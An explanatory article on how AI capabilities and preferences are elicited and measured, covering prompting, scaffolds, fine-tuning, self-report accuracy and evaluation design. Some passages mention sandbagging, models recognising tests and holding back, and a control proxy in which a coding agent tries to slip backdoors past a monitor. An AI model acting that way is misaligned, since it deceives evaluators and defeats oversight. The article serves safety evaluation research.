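# Elicitation methods for measuring AI capabilities and preferences

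## What eliciting a capability or a preference means

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A sampling rule turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats. Chatbots and software agents run on this loop. Elicitation means getting such a system to show what it can do or what it tends to choose. The term covers any procedure that, to measure either one, changes a model's prompt, tools, budget or weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or gives it a structured choice.

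Researchers study elicitation because the same model can score very differently depending on how it is tested. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) treat the model as its architecture and weights, and everything else as "background conditions", including the wording of the prompt, the sampling rule, the content filters, and the instructions a company inserts before the user's first message. Their running example is Kevin, a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will make more mistakes in a badly lit room, although his skill has not changed. A model's test score likewise depends on both the model and the procedure used to test it.

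Academic papers often leave out the procedure. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited the literature that evaluates language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models (models that can write out intermediate steps before answering) disclosed whether reasoning was on. They also estimate that about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models. To illustrate how modest losses compound, they calculate that if nine settings each preserve 90% of what the model could achieve, and the losses multiply, 39% is left. They acknowledge that real settings interact and can make up for one another, so the figure is only an illustration.

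### Capabilities, dispositions and the ambiguous wrong answer

A capability is what a model can achieve on a class of tasks with a stated set of elicitation methods and a stated budget of tokens, attempts, money or hours.

Suppose an evaluator asks how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult may take in a day, and a marking program checks for the character "8". One model declines and recommends a pharmacist, another writes "eight", and a third writes "12". All three score zero. The evaluator needs a different prompt for the first model, or a version trained not to refuse, and a better marking program for the second. Only the third result suggests missing knowledge, and even that model might answer correctly on a second attempt. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis" and lists unstable generation,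 ambiguous wording and answer parsing among the causes other than a lack of ability. Mistaking such failures for a lack of ability has produced false findings. Harding and Sharadin recount a case in which GPT-4 appeared to get worse at coding between updates, when it had only begun to format its code differently and the marking scheme could not process the new format.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as refusing medical questions or writing numbers as words. Many researchers call this a "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another that holds across wordings and settings. Using the word does not imply that the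 system has or lacks feelings.

Capabilities and preferences are hard to separate fully. A model that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate will do poorly on some persuasion tests, and we can't tell from the score alone whether it lacked the skill or the tendency. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, acknowledges having no precise way to distinguish skills from propensities. Harding and Sharadin offer a partial solution. They say a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task. "Attempt" has a minimal, testable meaning here. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that prints 57 because the prompt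 ordered it to print 57 fails the first half of the test, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

### Why a capability score is normally a lower bound

The definition just given requires only that the model succeed under some set of conditions. Finding one such set establishes the capability, but many failed attempts don't rule it out, because the model might succeed under conditions that weren't tried. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is absent, partially present and robustly present in a model. Safety evaluators would most like to show that a capability is absent, but a failed test supports that claim only to the extent that they searched thoroughly for better conditions.

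The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with better elicitation. Evaluators can't measure the gap with a single test, because the higher score is unknown until someone achieves it. The gap can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

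Even rewording a question exposes some of the gap. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that accuracy was substantially higher when a correct answer to any of several paraphrases counted than when only the original wording did. The difference was largest for models of middling strength. Some of it may reflect lucky guesses rather than hidden knowledge, since independent guesses at five wordings of a four-option question will include the right answer at least once 76% of the time.

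That is one way a score can be too high, hence the word "normally". Memorisation is another. If the test questions and answers were in the training data, a high score is evidence that the model recalls them, but little evidence that it has the skill. A prompt may also reveal the answer. The score can be read as a lower bound on the capability once the evaluator has ruled out such problems.

Risk assessment needs an upper bound on a model's capability, but a measured score is only a lower bound. Redwood Research's essay defines a capability evaluation as one meant to establish a level of performance that the model will not exceed in a particular deployment. To treat a score as that upper bound, evaluators have to argue that they elicited the capability at least as well as users, attackers or the model itself later will. This argument can be sound for a closed system facing a known set of adversaries.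 It is much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the evaluators' effort then has to match every future improvement in technique.

### Why preferences have no such bound

Suppose a new prompt raises a model's score on unseen arithmetic problems from 40% to 90%. If the prompt contained no answers, the model could already do at least that well, and the old score was too low. A preference score, however, isn't more accurate just because it is higher. If a new prompt raises the share of cautious choices in a set of gambles from 40% to 90%, it may have cleared up a misunderstanding about the stakes, or it may have pushed the model towards caution, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

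A model has a capability if it succeeds under at least one set of conditions, so an evaluator can reasonably search for the best prompt. A preference has to hold across wordings and settings, so the evaluator needs to test a representative range of them. Searching for the prompt with the most striking result biases the estimate of a preference, and the bias can be in either direction.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the contrast a mathematical form. The standard statistical model of test-taking sets the probability of success at

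$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which climbs in an S-shape from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For propensities they multiply two such curves:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here θ is a position on a scale such as risk aversion, success is likely only when θ is between the limits b_l and b_u, and A rescales the curve so that its peak is 1. (The final version also makes the curves steeper when the limits are close together.) One example in the paper is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser takes the third option and a timid one takes the first, so both miss the one with the highest expected value. As the upper limit goes to infinity,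 the second formula reduces to the first, so a capability is the special case in which θ cannot be too high.

The same experiments show how easily a preference score moves. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families in either direction along each scale, and measured the shift. An evaluator who wants to know what a model favours without such prompting has to check whether the ordinary test prompt also shifts the score.

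The one-sided logic returns in one case, when an evaluator asks how bad a model's behaviour can get under any input instead of what it usually does. The worst behaviour found is then a lower bound on the worst possible, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out. It tells the evaluator little about how the model normally behaves.

### The means available

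Prompting changes only the model's input text. A prompting strategy is a rule for turning a test item into an input, and the simplest rule places the item in a fixed sentence. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the item, and chain-of-thought prompting asks for intermediate steps before the answer. Harding and Sharadin think the examples make the model more likely to attempt the intended task, while the written steps make it more likely to succeed once it does.

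Sampling uses the randomness in a model's output. The evaluator draws many answers to the same question, then takes the most frequent one or uses a checker to select the best. The extra attempts count toward the budget. The selection rule is part of the procedure, so a result obtained with a checker that has access to the correct answer is not comparable to one obtained without such a checker.

A scaffold, or harness, is the program around a model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text it can use at one time) and decides when it acts or stops. Typically, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and adds the result to the context, and the loop continues until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The AI Security Institute also counts setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work as scaffolds. Harding and Sharadin suggest that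 a sufficiently complex scaffold is best regarded as making a new model, which is a good reason not to credit the bare model with the result.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a comparatively small dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are examples of the desired output. Fine-tuning brings out more of a model's capabilities than prompting, which often fails to elicit them fully, according to *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. But training can also teach the model a new skill. If very little compute brings out the behaviour, Harding and Sharadin take that as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

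Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples. The model makes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can therefore find strategies that no human would have demonstrated. Companies also use a version based on human ratings to make models refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly makes a model attempt harmful tasks less often, without changing how often it succeeds when it does try. Neither form of training is much use for finding an existing preference, because it can install the tendency the evaluator is looking for.

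Evaluators measure preferences mainly through structured choices, in which the model must pick one of a few options in each of many situations. The multiple-choice items of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have two options that appeal to opposite tendencies and a third that a strongly biased model should never pick, which helps to expose random answering. The items are kept easy because a model's choice between gambles doesn't show its attitude to risk if it can't work out the gambles. Such items can also introduce errors of their own. Romero and colleagues had one language model write 8,376 items for 28 propensities and another judge which range of the scale each item tested, without seeing the intended values. The judged range matched the intended one exactly on 30.5% of the items that could be compared, and was within one level of it at both ends on 83.2%.

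Percentages on a test are hard to interpret outside it, so evaluators of agents often use the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. They time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and find the length at which its success rate falls to the chosen level. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used a similar measure when it reported in February 2026 that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. "Reliably" is a stricter standard than 50%, so it gives a shorter horizon for the same model. Like any other capability score, a horizon is specific to the scaffold and budget used to measure it.

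### What depends on the results

Companies use such measurements to help decide how to release models. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This precaution was reasonable because a test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do.

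Many developers have also set risk thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they promise stronger protections. According to the same report, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025. These thresholds depend on good elicitation, because a poorly elicited model can score below a threshold that it would exceed with a skilled user. The AI Security Institute therefore relates its experiments to the skills, knowledge and computing resources of different malicious actors. Another concern is sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms on a test of an ability it has.

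Preference measurements help predict what a capable model will do when it has a choice. They are also used in research on the possible welfare of AI systems, which studies whether some of these systems have interests that count morally and what would serve those interests. A stable pattern of choices would be some evidence of what a system favours, though it would not show whether the system feels anything. Asking the model directly is much easier than observing its choices, but a self-report (a model's own statement about its abilities, inner states or preferences) is also an output that depends on the prompt and the training.

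## How far a model's reports about itself can be trusted

If models' answers about themselves were accurate, evaluators could ask one question instead of running a whole test and skip most of the other methods.

How an evaluator can check a model's report depends on what the report is about. If a model predicts that it has an 80% chance of fixing a bug, the evaluator can let it try. If it states a preference, the evaluator can compare the statement with the model's choices. Reports about inner states, such as a claim to have noticed an odd thought, are the hardest to check because researchers rarely have an independent measurement of the state.

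### Forecasts of success

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. The usual measure of a set of forecasts is the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where p_i is the forecast for task i, and y_i is 1 if the model solved the task and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect. Suppose a model claims 80% on each of ten tasks and solves five. Each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, each failure adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, and the average is 0.34. Someone who said 50% every time, without looking at the tasks, would have scored 0.25.

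The Brier score reflects both how closely a model's forecasts match its success rate and how well they separate successes from failures. Suppose the model had said 95% for the five tasks it solved and 65% for the five it failed. Its average forecast would still be 80%, which is 30 points too high, but the forecasts would separate the successes from the failures perfectly. Researchers measure this separation on its own with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

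Early results were encouraging. According to *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found the leading models of the time reasonably calibrated on questions held out from training. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 2022 paper distinguished whether an answer the model has already written is true from whether the model knows the answer to a given question.

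Models have forecast their own success less accurately on longer and harder tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 Python tasks, then had them attempt the same tasks separately. They told each model not to solve the problem yet and warned that overestimating itself could lead to a very costly mistake. They also turned off hidden reasoning, which a model could have used to solve the task before forecasting. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Only the Claude family improved on both measures as its models became more capable.

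In a second experiment, the models could act on their forecasts. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. They chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable tasks would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the context, yet every model's average forecast remained above 50%. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became much more profitable, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, but they got only slightly better at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

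Each model's decisions were consistent with its forecasts, since it accepted contracts when its stated confidence was above a fairly steady threshold. The forecasts were therefore good evidence of which contracts a model would accept, even though they were poor evidence of what it could do.

Familiarity with a task didn't reliably help either. In a third experiment, ten models gave a new forecast after every tool call on 499 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident.

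Three papers from 2026 extend the finding to newer models. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents judge finished code changes for 100 difficult software tasks, and the same underlying model wrote and judged the code. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models for forecasts before they began a set of command-line tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The team removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

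| Source | Model | Average forecast | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | about 86% | 73% |
| | Tmax-9B | about 77% | 55% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | about 80% | 42% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

The average forecasts range from 61% to 86%, while the success rates range from 10% to 73%. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but stated confidence clearly varies much less with difficulty than performance does.

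The conjectures are the most extreme case. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled nine of the 87, and its Brier score was 0.351, again worse than forecasting 50% every time. A constant forecast of 10% would have scored about 0.09, though nobody knew the right constant in advance. Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap, because a list of problems with high estimates will contain many overestimates. The model's estimates were more useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 24% of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and 7% of the rest. But there were only nine successes, and some shared a method of proof, so these results could easily change with another set of problems.

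### Whose ability the forecasts describe

If a model predicts better than chance which tasks it will solve, its predictions may reflect its own abilities, or only how hard the tasks are for language models in general. In one command-line task that Suvarna and colleagues describe, GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

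*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested whether models' predictions about their own performance reflect self-knowledge. The researchers asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about whether they could answer items from six benchmarks. For each pair of models, they looked at the items on which one said yes and the other said no. If the models had self-knowledge, the one that said yes should do better on those items. The relationship between confidence and performance was very weak, and it disappeared once the researchers allowed for one model being stronger overall. A model's confidence matched another model's performance about as well as its own.

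Mathematics was only an apparent exception. When Moran and Whiting read the reasoning, they found that the reasoning models had solved the problems before saying whether they could. That is a sensible way to answer, but it amounts to an ordinary capability test and takes about as much compute. The experiment also asked only for a yes or no, and finer-grained forecasts might show some self-knowledge that it missed.

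### Privileged access

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own mind that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without observing their own behaviour. The idea suggests a test for language models, since a model with privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour.

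In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second model did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as a sign that the first model had information its behaviour alone didn't supply.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the result is consistent with the model simulating its own replies, so it doesn't show that the model was observing its own states. For example, if someone asks a model whether its reply to a certain prompt would begin with a vowel, the model can work out the reply as it normally would and check the first letter. This kind of simulation counts as privileged access because no other model can run the computation in quite the same way, but it would not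 help a model report whether it has desires.

Song and colleagues (2025) compared models' verdicts on grammar with the probabilities the models assign to sentences, which researchers can read directly. A model's verdicts matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models', so the study found no sign that models have special access to their own knowledge of language. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 21 models, agreement depended on how similar two models were. In a second 2025 paper, Song and colleagues asked models to report their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. Another model could infer the temperature equally well from only the prompt and the text.

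A different approach is to change the model's inner state and see whether the model notices. Lindsey did this with Claude models in work first reported in 2025 and described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). While the model processes a prompt, the experimenter adds a pattern representing a concept to its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The prompt printed in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that a researcher will inject a "thought" on half the trials and asks whether it detects one. The prompt is the same whether or not there is an injection, so the model can't get the answer from the text. Some Claude models detected injections at a non-trivial rate and rarely reported one when there was no injection.

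Singh and colleagues object that every injected trial both alters the model's activations and puts the model in an unusual state, so a model could answer correctly by responding only to the unusual state. To separate the two, they added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. They used open models because the Claude model that Lindsey tested is not available outside Anthropic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original pattern, but they also reported injected thoughts on many of the new trials. Even when given a third option for manipulation through the text, they couldn't tell the prompted trials from the injected ones. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) questions another part of the claim, arguing that models detect that something is wrong but can't identify the injected concept.

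Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. When the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary ones that could not be inferred from the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell to nearly what they would get by always choosing the most common label.

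*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports, contrary to the negative reading, that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies (their tendencies to produce particular outputs), although the ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks. The disagreement is partly about standards. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents something about its own states, and a correct report alone cannot provide that. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number became too large would also be correct much of the time. Nobody has shown that an untrained model's statements about its inner states are reliable enough for evaluators to use as measurements.

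### Statements about behaviour and preferences

Developers often want to know what a model would do in situations that are expensive to stage, and one option is to ask the model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how accurate the answers are. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. For each evaluation, they measured how often a model showed the behaviour in different situations and asked the model to predict those rates.

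When models in one study predicted their own behaviour from a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24. Their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour at least as well (0.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better (0.35). The best predictor was the measured behaviour of other models (0.53), which can be obtained without asking the model anything.

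Some of these tests could barely detect self-knowledge. For example, models largely agree on which academic subjects are hard, so that evaluation involved almost no facts specific to one model. The failure is stronger evidence against self-knowledge on the evaluations of whether agents follow company policies, because models differ a great deal on those. But in those evaluations the models were shown only the opening of a long interaction.

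The only consistent effect of asking about "you" was on harmful behaviours, where the models' predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a survey technique that hides individual admissions by asking only how many items on a list are true, but it recovered nothing where direct questions had failed.

Stated preferences can be distorted in the same way. A model that says it would never flatter a user may be describing how well-behaved assistants act rather than how it acts itself. Researchers have to measure whether stated preferences match choices for each model and each kind of choice.

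### Why fluent reports can track nothing

Because of how it is trained, a model can talk easily about itself even when what it says doesn't depend on the state it describes. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict human writing, which is full of sentences such as "I'm hungry" and "I'd rather stay at home". It can learn to predict such sentences from the surrounding text equally well whether or not it has any state resembling hunger.

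Companies then train models to give answers that human raters approve of, which rewards whatever raters consider appropriate for an AI system to say. Raters can't see a model's activations, so two models that give the same answer about their feelings get the same rating, even if their internal states are completely different. This training therefore doesn't reward accuracy about those states. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, conclude that a current model's statement that it is in pain is little reason to believe it, and the same argument applies to a denial.

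Models' explanations of their own answers are unreliable too. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

### Training models to report accurately

Perez and Long propose training models to answer many kinds of questions about themselves that have known answers, such as what their capabilities and properties are. The evaluator would hold back whole categories of question from training and test the model on them afterwards. If the model answered those correctly too, it might have learned a general ability to consult its own states, and that ability might extend to questions about pain or desire, for which nobody knows the correct answers.

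As safeguards, the proposal would require developers to limit the influence of human writing about consciousness and remove incentives to give particular answers. Evaluators would check whether the model's reports stay consistent across contexts, whether similar models give similar reports, and whether the model maintains its reports when shown contrary evidence. They would also look inside the model for states that plausibly cause the reports.

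Some training results support the first half of the plan. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to be risk-seeking, and the models could describe this tendency when asked. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to weigh the features of a problem by randomly chosen amounts, and the models reported the weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from general knowledge about AI systems. However, Singh and colleagues note that such a model may have stored a fact about itself during training without being able to monitor what it is currently doing.

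The main objection to relying on training for accurate self-reports is that accuracy on checkable questions may not carry over to uncheckable ones. Training rewards any method that gets the known answers right. A model might draw on information about its internal states, or it might learn a separate shortcut for each type of question, and those shortcuts would be useless for a question about pain. Testing the model on types of question left out of training helps to distinguish these two methods, but evaluators can only score questions whose answers they can check. Trusting a model's reports about pain or desire therefore always depends on an argument that these are relevantly similar to the things it has learned to report.

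Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* corrects for this by retesting the model's abilities after training and scoring its predictions against the new results. No such correction exists for reports of pain, and Perez and Long accept that training might alter the states they want to study.

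Blandfort and Pawar's experiment tests only part of the proposal, which calls for a much wider range of questions and for safeguards they didn't use. But if training fails to transfer from one measurable behaviour to another, there is less reason to expect it to transfer to questions about consciousness. Perez and Long themselves say they are not confident the method will work.

### What a report is still good for

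A model's forecasts of its own success can help evaluators decide what to test first. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using an agent's confidence to rank tasks, but not treating it as a probability until someone has recalibrated it. Recalibration means collecting forecasts on tasks with known results and fitting a correction. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that such a correction reduced the average gap between forecasts and outcomes from 0.42 to 0.01. However, the model's AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected forecasts mostly reflected its overall success rate and were of little use for predicting which tasks it would solve.

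The wording of the question makes some difference. In the same study, telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced the gap to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It also seemed to help Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro tell good code from bad, though the samples were too small to be sure. Blandfort and Pawar found a higher correlation when they asked which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour (0.22) than when they asked for a rate (0.04). *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that inverted ratings of how much effort a task would take were better calibrated than the other self-ratings it tested, across all its models.

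A model's report about itself can also suggest what to investigate. If a model says it dislikes a type of task or knows a way around a safeguard, the evaluator has a specific claim to check with one of the more resource-intensive methods. Denials deserve less weight, because a model that says it lacks an ability may be repeating an answer that was rewarded in training, and researchers have trained models to deny things they know.

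## Deciding what the measurement must show

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a hospital's computer network. The model's success rate on a hundred hacking exercises wouldn't mean much unless the evaluator had decided who the hacker is, what tools they have and how much they can spend. *Best Practice* is July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. It advises evaluators to write down why they are testing and define precisely what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks).

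### The quantity to be estimated

We can write a capability as the highest expected score that any of a stated set of methods achieves within a stated budget:

$$C(M, T; E, B) = \max_{e \in E,\; c(e) \le B} \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(M, e, t)\,]$$

M is the model the evaluator starts from, and T is the class of tasks, including how often each kind of task t comes up. E is the set of elicitation methods the evaluator allows, which can include scaffolds and fine-tuning. One method e might be a particular prompt, and another might be the same prompt with ten samples and a rule for picking one. The score s might be 1 for a solved exercise and 0 for an unsolved one, and 𝔼 averages it over the tasks and over the randomness in the model's output. c(e) is the method's cost per task, and B is the most it may cost. Fine-tuning and long searches for a good prompt also cost money up front, so the evaluator has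 to state whether B covers that.

For example, suppose a model solves 20% of the hacking exercises with a plain prompt at $1 per exercise, 35% with ten samples and a selection rule at $10, and 60% with a scaffold at $40. The model's capability is then 20% on a budget of $5 per exercise, 35% on $20 and 60% on $50.

The formula takes the maximum over methods, not over runs. If a model solves an exercise once in thirty tries, its expected score on one try is 1/30. The evaluator can claim a higher score only if E includes a method that makes many tries, recognises a successful one, and fits within B.

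The purpose of the test determines E and B. To predict how a model will perform for ordinary customers, an evaluator should include only the methods those customers use. The International Network says elicitation doesn't always mean looking for a model's upper limit. When evaluators compare several models, it recommends always grading the outputs the same way. The prompts can differ if the goal is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

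For a preference, the evaluator should report the average result over a stated range of wordings and settings instead of the maximum, along with how widely the results vary around that average.

### Bounding what people can do and what the model might do

In Redwood Research's account, elicitation is the third of four steps in assessing a risk. The evaluator first chooses a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a coding agent inserts into a company's software each month. The evaluator then builds a proxy task that is safe to run, such as programming exercises in which the model tries to get a backdoor past a monitor. The third step is to elicit the model's best performance on the proxy, and the fourth is to use the result to estimate a limit on the risk metric.

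The essay distinguishes two purposes for elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation puts a bound on what people could get a model to do by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation puts a bound on what the model might do when real inputs bring out behaviour that the test inputs didn't. The techniques overlap, but the two bounds need different evidence.

A company that sells access to a coding agent and also uses it on its own software faces two risks. Customers might use the agent to attack other people, and the agent might plant backdoors in the company's code without being asked.

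To put a limit on what customers could do, the company can hire a red team, a group that plays the attackers. The company then has to ask whether the red team is more capable than the people it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists, are probably more skilled, and can read the same published research. If they can't get the agent to carry out a serious attack, the terrorists probably can't either. The company has to repeat the exercise as techniques improve.

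The company learns much less about backdoors from a red team's skill, because the attacker would be the agent rather than a human. The agent might recognise the exercises as a test and hold back, or it might meet something in the real code that no exercise contained. The company therefore needs a stand-in for the agent at its worst. It could prompt or train a copy of the agent to plant backdoors as well as possible, and run that copy against the same monitoring. It also needs a reason to believe that the copy is at least as good at this as the real agent would be. One reason could be that the agent can't deliberately underperform, or that training removed any underperformance, though training can fail to do that.

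Redwood Research considers it fairly straightforward to compare a red team with human attackers. That seems right when the attackers are a small pool of amateurs. It's harder when the product has millions of users, because the red team then has to match the most capable of them, and the company doesn't know who they are.

### The assumed user and the evaluator's access

The malicious actors that the AI Security Institute considers differ in skill, knowledge and computing power, and each difference affects which methods belong in E. A novice with a chat subscription can reword a question or copy a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) from the internet. But the novice can't tell a correct laboratory procedure from a plausible but wrong one, so an evaluator who lets an expert pick the best of ten answers is measuring something the novice couldn't do. A skilled programmer with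 a few thousand dollars can write a scaffold and run hundreds of attempts. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, so the evaluator has to try that too.

A profile of the assumed user can be quite specific. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, describes one kind of attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. This profile is meant to guide protection against theft and sabotage, but an evaluator could write an equally detailed one for elicitation.

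Evaluators can only apply the methods that their own access permits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access:

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and outputs, and in some cases the written reasoning, a version without refusal training, and a way to turn off safety filters | Prompting, repeated sampling, scaffolds around the model |
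| Grey-box | Also token probabilities, some activations, sampling settings, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Direct estimates of how likely an answer is, training the model on the task |
| White-box | Also all activations and gradients (the signals that tell training how to adjust the weights), and a free choice of training objective | Changing the model's internal states, searching them for hidden knowledge |

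An evaluator who can see token probabilities needs fewer samples. Suppose a model gives the one-token answer "8" to a question 30% of the time. An evaluator who draws 100 samples will estimate that rate with a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, whereas one who can see the probabilities can read the rate directly. The advantage is smaller for long answers, because there are many ways to write a correct one.

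Companies have reasons to withhold deeper access. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, fine-tuning can produce a harmful version, and staff have to supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving evaluators restricted accounts. They think grey-box access is already feasible, partly because companies have provided parts of it before. They reported that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

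The time available also limits which methods evaluators can use. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In that time, evaluators mostly have to use tools they already have, and can't build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed tests. If the assumed user has months, or can fine-tune a model that the evaluator could only prompt, a low score doesn't set an upper bound on what that user could do.

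### Baseline, pilot and separate test tasks

The AI Security Institute's checklist for elicitation experiments includes a baseline, which is the same model's score on the same tasks with a plain, stated procedure. If a model scores 60% with a new scaffold, the evaluator needs its score without the scaffold to tell how much the scaffold contributed. Human scores help the evaluator judge whether 10% on a test is a good result or a poor one.

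A pilot is a small run that reveals faults before the full run. The International Network recommends checking early results against scores that the developer or others have published. A score far below the published one is a reason to check whether the company hosting the model is running a compressed copy or formatting the input wrongly.

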